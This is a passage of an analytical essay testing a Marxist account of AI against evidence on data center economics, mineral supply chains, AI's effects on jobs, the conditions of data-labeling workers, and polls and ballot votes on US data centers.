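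Data centers create few permanent jobs for their cost. Creekstone Energy, another developer in Utah, promised to invest $17 billion over 20 years and create 106 jobs in exchange for a tax reduction, according to Clarke's *Creekstone Energy, LLC Commits $17 Billion to Millard County Data Center Project*. That is about $160 million per job. The ratio slightly exaggerates the problem, since much of the money buys equipment that workers elsewhere make, and construction temporarily employs far more people.

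Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, offers the strongest evidence that they benefit local budgets. The legislature's research commission reported in 2024 that data centers supplied up to 31% of local revenue in places with a mature industry. They need few schools or roads, so most of that money is available for other residents. But the state can bear much of the cost of these local gains. The commission found that the state's sales tax exemption had cost $928 million in a single year. It also found that a typical data center employed about 50 people full time.

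Competition between states strengthens Robinson's argument. If Utah and Nevada both cut their taxes to attract the same data center, the winner taxes it at a lower rate than either state would have charged without the competition. Each state may be acting sensibly for its own residents, but the country still gets only one data center, and the owner keeps money that would otherwise have gone to the public.

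### Pax Silica

Data centers use chips, cables and batteries that come from far away. In December 2025, the US State Department launched "Pax Silica", a program for allied supply chains in AI, chips and minerals. Robinson uses the name for a new world order. "Pax" is Latin for peace, and silica is the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips.

The program's founding declaration is not a treaty. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first months of 2026. Members' contributions include South Korea's memory chips, Australia's mines, and the Gulf states' energy and money. China is not a member and is the main reason for the program. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and has restricted exports during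 trade disputes.

Most of the mineral deals are between two governments. In October 2025 the United States and Australia each promised to put at least $1 billion into mining and processing projects within six months. One of the planned projects, which Japan also supports, would recover gallium at an alumina refinery in Western Australia. Gallium, a by-product of aluminum processing, goes into some data center semiconductors, and China produces nearly all of it.

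The Australian deal is hard to call extractivism, because Australia has its own regulators, sells at a negotiated price and could have refused. Aboriginal communities near a particular mine may see it differently. The effort by a group of governments to manage without Chinese refineries also looks more like rivalry between states than the work of a single transnational class.

The Democratic Republic of Congo has much less power to refuse. It signed a strategic partnership with the United States on 4 December 2025, the same day it and Rwanda signed a US-brokered peace agreement in Washington. The partnership gives American and allied investors preferential access to some of Congo's mineral projects. Congo's president, Félix Tshisekedi, had offered access to minerals earlier that year while seeking American help against an armed rebellion. He wanted the deal, but rebels held two of his country's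 largest eastern cities, which weakened his bargaining position.

### From a Congolese mine to a server

Coltan is an ore that contains tantalum, a metal that holds a lot of electric charge in a small space. Congo supplies about 40% of the world's tantalum. Around 15% of the world total comes from Rubaya, a group of mines in the eastern province of North Kivu, where men dig the ore by hand for a few dollars a day. In January 2026 a collapse there killed more than 200 people, according to the rebel administration.

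The Rwanda-backed armed group M23 took control of Rubaya in 2024. UN investigators estimated that it collected about $800,000 a month from taxes on the coltan trade. They also found that at least 120 tonnes of coltan a month crossed into Rwanda, where traders mixed it with Rwandan ore and exported it. Rwanda denies backing the group and smuggling the minerals.

Smelters, many of them in China, turn the ore into tantalum powder. Manufacturers press the powder around a wire and heat it to make capacitors, parts that store a little charge and release it quickly. An AI chip's demand for current can jump within a tiny fraction of a second. Capacitors on the circuit board keep the voltage steady when that happens. Many server boards include tantalum ones.

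Investigators have documented the supply chain as far as Rwanda, where tantalum from different mines is mixed. After that, nobody can tell which mine the tantalum came from, so it is impossible to prove that a particular server in Michigan contains metal from Rubaya. Some of Rubaya's tantalum almost certainly ends up in data centers, but phones, cars and jet engines also contain tantalum, and AI's share of the demand is unclear.

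Rubaya fits the definition of extractivism far better than the Hansel Valley does. The diggers take the risk, armed men tax them, and most of the value goes to companies thousands of miles away. The same inequality appears when servers are discarded. Aczel and colleagues project that AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, and UNRIC notes that low-income economies with limited safeguards process much of this kind of waste.

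### Does AI lie behind the wars?

Robinson calls the pursuit of resources for AI "the big picture behind the global maelstrom", and his examples include Venezuela, Iran, and the wars in Congo and Sudan. A conflict that would have happened without demand from data centers is poor evidence for this claim, even if AI companies buy something from the country involved.

Minerals are a well-documented source of funding for the war in Congo. But the M23 resumed fighting in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the conflict grew out of the aftermath of the 1994 Rwandan genocide and older disputes over land and citizenship. Armed groups were already profiting from coltan in 2000, when demand for mobile phones and game consoles drove up the price. AI may now be adding to their income, but showing this would require evidence that data center orders had raised the price of tantalum, the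 metal extracted from coltan, and that the M23's revenue had risen with it.

Sudan's war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that refused to merge into the army on the generals' terms. Both sides finance themselves partly with gold. Electronics of every kind account for only about 7% of world gold demand, and most buyers want jewelry, bars or coins. If AI companies stopped buying gold, neither side's income would change much.

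Venezuela has the world's largest proven oil reserves, and President Trump spoke openly about American companies pumping that oil after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. This supports a claim about resources in general, but the link to AI is weak because oil generates less than 1% of US electricity and the new data centers run mostly on gas and the other sources that supply the grid. The US government had also been trying to remove Maduro for years and had indicted him on drug charges in 2020.

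The conflict with Iran likewise has causes decades older than the AI boom, including Iran's nuclear program and its hostility to Israel. The US military used AI in the war there, but that doesn't mean it went to war to secure resources for AI. Robinson's list also includes immigration raids in American cities. Surveillance software may help agents find people, but the raids don't provide anyone with minerals or electricity.

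Robinson could answer that he means capital's search for resources as a whole, of which AI is the newest and most resource-intensive part. That claim is more defensible, but the explanation would then have to rest mostly on oil, gold and older rivalries.

Greenland, which Robinson also mentions, supports his argument better. It has large rare earth deposits, and some American officials have openly discussed their value. But Trump first proposed buying the island in 2019, before the AI boom, and rare earth magnets are used mostly in cars, wind turbines, appliances and weapons, not data centers.

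## Workers: job loss, deskilling and data labeling

AI companies need people as well as land, power and minerals, and what they build can leave other people with less work. Robinson writes that AI speeds up a process in which labor is "deskilled, made precarious, and expelled". These changes don't have to occur together. A hospital can make a nurse's job insecure without changing the skill it takes, and a bank can automate one job without making the others worse.

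### Automation, deskilling, algorithmic management and precarious work

If an airline lets a chatbot handle every refund request, its refund clerks lose their jobs, and people who do similar work at other airlines lose bargaining power. If the software costs the equivalent of $12 an hour, a clerk earning $20 who asks for $22 is in a weak position, even if her employer never installs it. Al-Gharib (2026), in *Struggles intensify against AI data centers*, recalls Marx's view that machinery gives the ruling class new weapons against workers, and also predicts that AI won't replace most human labor. That forecast is risky while models are improving so fast, but the threat of replacement can hold down wages whether or not it proves correct.

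Deskilling means splitting up a skilled job so that most of it needs little skill. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, gave the classic account in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). In his account, managers study how skilled workers do a job, take over the planning and hand out the rest as simple tasks. Braverman took part of his explanation from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week. Ten of those hours need an expert who earns $40 an hour, and anyone could do the rest for $18 an hour. Employing the expert for all 40 hours costs $1,600, while employing the expert for 10 hours and a cheaper worker for 30 costs $940. The employer also becomes less dependent on the expert, and the cheaper worker is easy to replace.

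Something similar happened to a scientist quoted in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers and contractors) and the advocacy group TechEquity. A contractor recruited people with PhDs for their knowledge of biology, then gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. But deskilled workers can still have bargaining power. Assembly lines broke up craft work in the car industry, but American car workers later won high wages because a strike could stop the whole line.

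In algorithmic management, software sets the pace of work, scores it and sometimes punishes workers. Many workers who rate AI answers have an estimated time for each task. A rater at the contractor Telus described being paid for only five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, mostly without pay, and some suspected that an automated system had flagged them by mistake. Employers who can't see what workers are doing have to keep them willing, partly through decent pay, and constant monitoring reduces that need. It can also discourage workers from forming a union, as Steffens, who works with unions on AI policy, told a US House committee.

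Precarious work lacks secure hours, pay or contracts. Katie Wells of the AI Now Institute says some hospitals hire nurses through gig apps, which often lets them avoid paying for benefits. These nurses need as much skill as any others. But they may never meet the other people on the app, and a nurse who complains may not get another shift.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this estimate from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend to 2026, which gives 33.4 million jobs, and compared it with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April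 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The missing jobs are therefore mostly jobs that were never created, and their number depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had been expected to grow half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, the estimate would fall by more than 1.1 million jobs. The researchers also say that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in the main office industries to late 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, too late to have started the decline, although AI may have prolonged it.

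Entry-level job postings are somewhat better evidence. In industries that use a lot of AI, their share of all postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). These partnerships might bias the estimate in either direction, because AI companies may not want to be blamed for missing jobs, but a large number also makes their products look more capable.

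### Studies that try to isolate AI's effect

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. They found no widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms rose about 6% from November 2022, and even the most exposed group grew 4%.

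Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Growth in those less exposed jobs accounts for nearly half of the gap. The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025, so it is still widening.

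Firms mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, so "expelled" is the wrong word for those who were never hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.

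The pattern doesn't fit Braverman's account either. An employer trying to cheapen skilled work would replace expensive veterans with beginners and software, but these employers are keeping the veterans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes better for book knowledge than for knowledge gained from experience. If so, firms may run short of experienced people in ten years, which would strengthen the bargaining position of those who remain.

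Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, studied how new graduates fared after late 2022 based on their college major's exposure to AI. They measured exposure by the jobs each major's graduates used to take, so the later spread of AI couldn't affect the measure. The Census Bureau's summary reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. The design is careful, but computer science majors were also graduating into a slump in technology hiring that had causes other than AI.

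By contrast, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that AI exposure doesn't appear to be behind the weak job market for young graduates. The institute has close ties to unions and no obvious reason to play down harm to workers. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly but is still lower than in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

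The evidence on pay is even less clear. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared wages before and after 2023 in 321 occupations, using records of how much people in each one use Anthropic's Claude. They estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations, with the largest losses in the lowest-paid quarter and no measurable loss among top earners. They found no effect on employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but not in base pay. Edlich and Slok's wage estimate may partly reflect the pandemic's aftermath. Restaurants and other low-wage employers that make little use of AI gave unusually large raises during the labor shortage, which could make office jobs at similar pay look worse.

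My reading of all this in class terms would be easy to overdo, since the evidence is so recent.

Young people are clearly finding it harder to get office jobs that are exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the cause. The "jobs apocalypse" that Robinson predicts had not arrived by mid-2026, but a calm labor market in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030. The people losing out so far are mostly young graduates. Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* headline about Americans without college degrees having one of their best job markets in years. Young graduates are working class if class is defined by ownership, but they aren't who most Americans mean by the term.

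### Workers who gain from AI

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, and 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI. The survey misses people who were turned down for a job because of AI, since rejected applicants rarely learn the reason.

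The evidence on output is stronger. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covers 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it passed some of their know-how to beginners. Beginners gain skill this way, but experts lose some of their advantage over them. Braverman would have recognized the transfer of the experts' knowledge to something their employer controls. Whether either group earns more depends on bargaining, because solving 15% more problems doesn't automatically raise an agent's pay by the same amount.

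Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech to a Federal Reserve conference, that lower- and middle-income workers might benefit most from AI's effect on productivity. Barr also warned that people who lose their jobs to a new technology can suffer large and lasting harm.

### Why a falling labor share doesn't prove that AI is responsible

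Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

Workers' share of income can fall even as their pay rises. If workers receive $50 of every $100 in income, and their pay rises 4% while other income rises 8%, they then receive $52, but their share falls from 50% to 49.1%. International Business Times makes the same point, noting that profits have grown much faster than pay.

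The decline also began long before generative AI. A different official measure, which covers most private business and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay, stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) shows that the share for businesses outside farming peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT. Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001 in a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, Sunil (2026) names globalization and weaker unions as causes alongside automation.

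AI could lower labor's share of income without replacing any workers. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, which counts as income from capital although it isn't profit. The chips in the earlier example add $40 billion of depreciation a year, about 0.1% of a $33 trillion economy. High profits at a chipmaker such as Nvidia also lower labor's share.

To attribute the decline to automation, economists would need to show that the labor share fell more in firms or industries that adopted AI than in similar ones that didn't. Robinson's theory of overaccumulation requires only that pay lag behind output, whatever the cause, so the falling labor share is better evidence for the argument of his books than for his claim about AI.

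### What data workers do

Data workers label images, moderate content, write sample answers and check what AI models produce. A rater might see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Other workers try to provoke a model into producing something dangerous, so that its developers can fix the problem before customers find it. Some workers manually perform tasks that a company advertises as automated.

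AI companies mostly buy this labor through contractors. The 160 American data workers in the union's survey named 28 contractors. One of the largest, GlobalLogic, belongs to the Japanese company Hitachi and supplies raters to Google. It hires some of these raters through at least seven subcontractors. The Nation (2025) reports that raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of their coworkers' wages because the agencies took a cut.

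Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Many waited at their computers for tasks to appear, usually without pay. At that wage and those hours, waiting another eight hours a week unpaid would lower earnings to $11.76 an hour. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Several still valued the job because they could work from home while managing an illness or caring for a child.

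Experts can earn much more, but not reliably. In Sozai's *I Tracked Down the Hidden Workers*, a transcript of a documentary by the journalist Karen Hao, a woman with an Ivy League PhD describes working for the contractor Mercor. Mercor hired her at $55 an hour and ended the project after two weeks. Later it offered her $45 and then $35. Another contract paid $101 an hour. She worked 40 hours as fast as she could, and the contract ended the next day.

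### The homeless workers behind ChatGPT

Robinson writes that one report "tracked down the workers" behind ChatGPT and found that some were homeless because their wages were so low. He very probably means Hao's documentary *I Tracked Down the Hidden Workers Secretly Powering ChatGPT*, which the media nonprofit More Perfect Union released in May 2026. Hao says that more than one in five data workers had experienced homelessness. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, traces the figure to the 2025 union survey.

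That survey covered people in the United States who worked on many AI products, including Google's, and it didn't single out ChatGPT. Of those who answered, 22%, or about 35 people if all 160 did, said they had at some point been homeless because they couldn't find or move to housing they could afford. The published result doesn't show whether they were data workers at the time, so it can't establish that data work made them homeless. People who have been homeless may be more likely to take such work because they have few other options.

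The sample in TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* isn't representative either. The organizers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and the introduction says the results will support groups "working to build worker power". Unhappy workers had more reason to answer. The report also has some careless numbers. For example, the share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist in the United States, but not of how common they are.

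### Kenya and the Philippines

The best-known case is in Kenya. In 2023 *Time* found that workers there for Sama, a San Francisco contractor, typically earned less than $2 an hour labeling offensive text for ChatGPT, as UCLA Anderson Review recounts. OpenAI said it believed it was paying $12.50 an hour, but CMSWire's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* quotes a worker named Mathenge as saying he and his colleagues earned about $1. By these figures, about 8% of OpenAI's payment reached Mathenge, though the payment also had to cover Sama's other costs.

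In 2023, the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Scale AI. They often earned less than the minimum wage, and the company delayed or cancelled some payments, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

More recent reporting suggests that insecurity has spread to better-educated workers. The Pulitzer Center published an investigation of Mindrift, which advertises worldwide for highly skilled AI tutors. Its reporters collected thousands of the company's job postings and found that applicants were not promised work. They concluded that such companies use long lists of recruits to win contracts from large technology firms. For a 2025 report, the labor rights group Equidem interviewed data workers and content moderators in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines. Many described serious psychological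 harm from what they had to watch.

American data workers see disturbing material too. One Telus worker told the union about videos of people dying. Another, in Richmond, Virginia, earned $14 an hour. The Kenyan workers earned a fraction of that, though a dollar buys more in Nairobi.

### Organizing and lawsuits

Data workers have some leverage because AI companies need their judgments, but they have trouble using it. They work alone at home for dozens of contracting firms, many have signed nondisclosure agreements, and US labor law doesn't protect independent contractors who try to form a union.

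Some data workers have organized anyway. Turkopticon, a group of workers on Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, got Amazon to change its policy on rejected work. GlobalLogic raters have organized with the Alphabet Workers Union. In Nairobi, workers who had moderated or labeled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in 2023 to form an African Content Moderators Union, and in April 2025 unions from several countries met in the city to launch a global alliance of content moderators.

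The main Kenyan lawsuits concern Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over pay and psychological harm, and more than 180 moderators sued in 2023 over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases proceed. In California, workers sued Scale AI in late 2024 and Surge AI in 2025, claiming the companies had misclassified them as contractors and underpaid them.

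A California bill introduced in 2026, AB 2653, would have the state buy AI tools only if the data work behind them met certain labor standards, wherever the workers lived. That would put pressure on the company at the top of the supply chain, which contractors' employees can rarely do themselves.

### A shared interest or a shared opponent?

Robinson's global working class would include an office worker in Ohio who processes insurance claims, a data worker in Nairobi who rates a model's answers about insurance, and a man who digs coltan by hand in Congo. But the office worker's opponent is an insurance company that buys AI, the data worker's is a contractor, and the miner has to deal with traders and an armed group. An AI company connects all three workers, though only the data worker is likely to know its name.

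Their immediate interests can also conflict. If the Nairobi worker does her job well, the model may replace the Ohio worker. In the American survey, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% expected it to replace their own. A halt to data center construction might protect the Ohio worker for a few years but could cost the other two some income. And when AI companies shift data work to American experts, as Hao reports, workers in Kenya may lose contracts.

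All three would benefit from the right to organize without losing their jobs, but a union in Ohio doesn't raise wages in Nairobi. The two data workers, in Kenya and the United States, share a much more concrete interest, because a contractor can make them compete for the same work. A minimum standard that applied in both countries would help both workers, unless it was so high that the work moved to a third country.

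Robinson could say that these conflicts exist only because a few owners decide who works and on what terms, and that all three groups would be better off if workers controlled the technology. That may be true, but a shared interest in a different economic system gives them little reason to support one another's demands in this one.

People without a common material interest sometimes act together. Tim Newman, a labor researcher in Hao's documentary, points to garment workers, who built coalitions with consumers, investors and students. After the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people, unions got over 200 clothing brands to sign a binding safety agreement. Students in America and Europe campaigned for the agreement even though they had nothing to gain materially from safer factories in Dhaka.

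## Is opposition in the United States a working-class struggle?

The United States is the best place to test Robinson's conclusion that the data center fight is a class struggle, because pollsters there have asked about data centers repeatedly and dozens of towns have voted on them. He might mean that the pursuit of profit harms opponents, that most opponents are workers, or that opponents see themselves as a class. The American evidence bears on each claim differently.

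### Opposition by income, education and party

In March, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults whether they would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area. It also asked about a nuclear plant, which makes a useful comparison. Adding the "somewhat oppose" and "strongly oppose" answers gives these shares:

| Group | Oppose a local AI data center | Oppose a local nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 53% |
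| Household income under $50,000 | 71% | 56% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 74% | 60% |
| Over $100,000 | 67% | 45% |
| High school or less | 70% | 51% |
| Some college | 72% | 55% |
| College graduates | 72% | 52% |
| Republicans | 63% | 43% |
| Independents | 74% | 54% |
| Democrats | 75% | 57% |

Income makes little difference to views on data centers. The margin of error for a third of the sample is about seven points, so the gaps between income groups could easily be chance. Education makes even less difference, while the gap between the parties is 12 points. Only 37% of the richest group worry a great deal about data centers' environmental impact, compared with 48% of the poorest group and 54% of the middle one, but the richest oppose having one nearby almost as often as the other groups.

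Opposition then grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a rise from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in one that ended in July. These figures are probably lower than Gallup's because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and in July a quarter of them did. By August, opposition had reached 75% in a poll by the climate news site Heatmap. The labor historian Brecher (2026) recounts in *The Data Center Rebellion* that Heatmap had found the public evenly split a year earlier, with 43% in support and 42% against.

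People's expectations of AI barely changed during the months that Annenberg covered. Heavy users of AI also opposed local data centers about as often (60%) as people who never used it (64%). Both findings count against describing the opposition as a revolt against AI itself. Class position doesn't explain the increase in opposition either, since few people are likely to have changed class between March and July. News coverage, electricity bills and the number of new proposals are more likely causes.

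### Why income doesn't settle the question

A Marxist would reply that class depends on ownership, which these tables don't record. Starting around 1980, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright surveyed people about whether they owned a business, how many people they employed and whether they supervised anyone at work. Pollsters could measure class more directly by adding a few such questions to their data center surveys and comparing owners with employees.

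Even without that survey, it is fairly clear that most opponents are workers by ownership. If one adult in ten owned a business or was self-employed, and all of them opposed data centers, they would still make up only 14% of the 71% who are opposed. But the same holds for supporters, because if all the owners were instead among the 27% in favor, 63% of that group would still be workers.

Most opponents are probably workers, but that is weak evidence of a class struggle. The difference between how often owners and employees oppose data centers would be more informative. If both groups opposed them at the same rate, many opponents would still be workers, but the issue would not divide people by class.

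### Who does the resisting?

Opinion polls can't show who organizes the opposition, and two writers in *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, disagreed about it in the spring of 2026. In *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), the sociologist Holly Buck argued that campaigns for moratoriums rely on "not in my backyard" politics, and she attributed the resistance to the educated middle class. A few days later, Aaron Regunberg of the advocacy group Public Citizen described the resistance as a working-class coalition. Buck acknowledged that nobody had studied the question rigorously.

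In *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare* (2026), the data scientist Geoff Holtzman then matched 1,479 operating, proposed or canceled data centers to census data on their neighborhoods. He did this "non-rigorous study", as he called it, in one day. He found that 19.0% of data centers in the poorer neighborhoods faced resistance, compared with 3.8% in the richest, according to Brecher, who calls the movement's participants "overwhelmingly non-affluent".

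The reported gap between income groups is probably too large. Holtzman also reports pushback against 16.5% of the projects still in the pipeline and 58.5% of those canceled or suspended, so the rate for all proposals must be above 16.5%. But four income groups of equal size, with rates between 3.8% and 19.0%, would average about 15% at most. The comparison therefore seems to include data centers already operating, which tend to be in richer areas and many of which opened before there was any backlash. Including them would make rich neighborhoods look more tolerant than they are.

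A neighborhood's income also may not match that of the people who resist, since the few residents who start a campaign in a poor area may be its wealthiest. Still, Holtzman's results make it hard to argue that the resistance comes mainly from rich neighborhoods.

### Homeowners at public hearings

Research on housing disputes gives reason to suspect that hearings attract an unrepresentative group of people. For *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer matched the names of speakers at planning and zoning meetings in eastern Massachusetts to voter and property records. Nearly three-quarters of the speakers owned their homes, compared with under half of all registered voters. Most speakers opposed new housing.

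*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) cites this work in its study of local resistance to data centers. The same reasons probably apply to data center hearings. They take place on weekday evenings and can run for hours, which makes it hard for a nurse on the late shift to attend. A renter who expects to move in a year has less reason to come.

Homeowners can be workers, but a house is usually the most valuable thing a worker owns, and fear that it will lose value would be enough to bring her to a hearing about a data center or an apartment building. Robinson would have to show how opposition to data centers differs from opposition to apartments. Electricity bills are one possible difference, because renters pay them too.

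Miklian also cites a study of fracking in New York State, which found that residents were more likely to win a local ban where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. A data center developer may buy land from only a handful of sellers, leaving nearly every other property owner nearby with nothing to gain. This could explain why homeowners, farmers and renters often oppose data centers together, and it has more to do with who receives money from the project than with relations between workers and employers.

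Researchers could apply the Massachusetts method to data centers, since many towns publish minutes that name the speakers. Until someone does, the claim that workers lead the resistance rests on Holtzman's evidence about neighborhoods and on organizers' impressions. Convergence, for example, credits low-income people with a leading role, but it is a magazine for organizers who hope to build that kind of movement.

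### The November 2026 ballots

Voting takes less time than sitting through a hearing, and many renters vote. Miklian identified 42 ballot questions about data centers in the elections of 3 November 2026, across 39 jurisdictions in eight states. Four of the questions were on the same ballot in Wilmington, Ohio. The side seeking to restrict or reject data centers won all 42, with 60% to 88% of the vote. Thirty-two were binding and ten were advisory.

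Other counts differ slightly. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one exception, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays a Bloomberg headline about a single town that voted in favor. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that 45 of 46 measures passed. The sources evidently counted different measures, but the overall result is the same.

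The restrictive side's median share was 77%, close to the 75% in Heatmap's August poll, so people apparently meant what they told pollsters. But the towns weren't a random sample, because a question usually reaches the ballot only where someone has already made it an issue.

Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted for Donald Trump. In Trenton, Ohio, Trump won 77% of the two-party vote and the side favoring restrictions won almost 80%. If the same people voted both times, at least 57% of them supported both, or nearly three-quarters of Trump's voters there. But the polls find Republicans less opposed than Democrats. Developers have been moving into rural areas, which mostly vote Republican, and this could explain why so many of the towns are Republican.

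The votes provide little evidence about class, because a secret ballot doesn't record anyone's job or property. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were concerned about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. An employer with a large electricity bill could share all of those concerns.

### Do local restrictions stop construction?

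Miklian mainly studies whether resistance works. He listed 2,191 data center projects and matched them to 603 local restrictions, such as moratoriums, in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 534 of these restrictions in 2026. More than half of the counties (256) had no recorded project when they first acted, and their governments were mostly preparing for proposals that hadn't arrived.

To measure the effect on construction, he compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement with 788 other projects. By October 2026, construction had started on 16% of the 110 and 47% of the 788. The restrictions may not explain all of this gap. Developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which left them at most ten months to break ground, so some might not have started by October even without a restriction.

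Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size. The difference in how likely projects were to start shrank from 31 percentage points to about 8. The 95% interval runs from 17 points less likely to 2 points more likely, so the data are compatible with a large effect and with none. Matching by county adds uncertainty, because a city's moratorium doesn't apply in neighboring townships. Some restrictions also exempt projects already under review, as one in Independence, Missouri, did for a Nebius data center.

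Miklian expected the effect to be largest where residents had organized before the vote, but he found the opposite. Construction had started on 17 of 71 projects in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, but on only one of 39 in counties without it. After the same adjustments, the difference was 19 points, and this interval (7 to 31) excludes zero. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to fight, but that by then a moratorium on new applications comes too late to stop the project. In Birmingham, Alabama, the city council paused new applications for large data centers but let two projects already in permitting continue.

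"No recorded opposition" may also mean that opposition existed but nobody recorded it. Language models checked 100 entries from one of his sources on opposition groups and found full evidence for the named group in only seven and partial evidence in ten. I would therefore put little weight on the split, even though its interval looks reassuring.

These results complicate Robinson's picture of "struggle from below". A council that passes a moratorium before any developer arrives may be responding to a fight in the next county or doing routine planning. Miklian found signs that restrictions spread between counties where the same opposition group works, but the estimates are inconclusive.

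He makes a stronger point about bargaining power. A company's threat to build elsewhere frightens officials who want its investment, but residents trying to keep the company out would welcome it. The structural power that Robinson attributes to AI's owners is much weaker where residents oppose a project.

### Trump voters and socialists on the same side

Robinson's claim about consciousness depends on what opponents think they are fighting. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed about 3,200 adults in June and found that 65% opposed a local data center. When asked to explain their views in their own words, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Republicans and Democrats used mostly the same words, although Democrats mentioned the environment more often.

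People who worry about water may also blame the rich for the shortage. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, says rural Texans connected tax breaks for data centers with "the same people who are closing our schools". The University of Michigan's graduate employee union is among the opponents of a data center that the university and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan to build in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan. Nathan Kim, a union member, described to Truthout a "built-up resentment and hatred of Big Tech". Brecher describes a similar belief across the country that wealthy and powerful people are threatening ordinary people.

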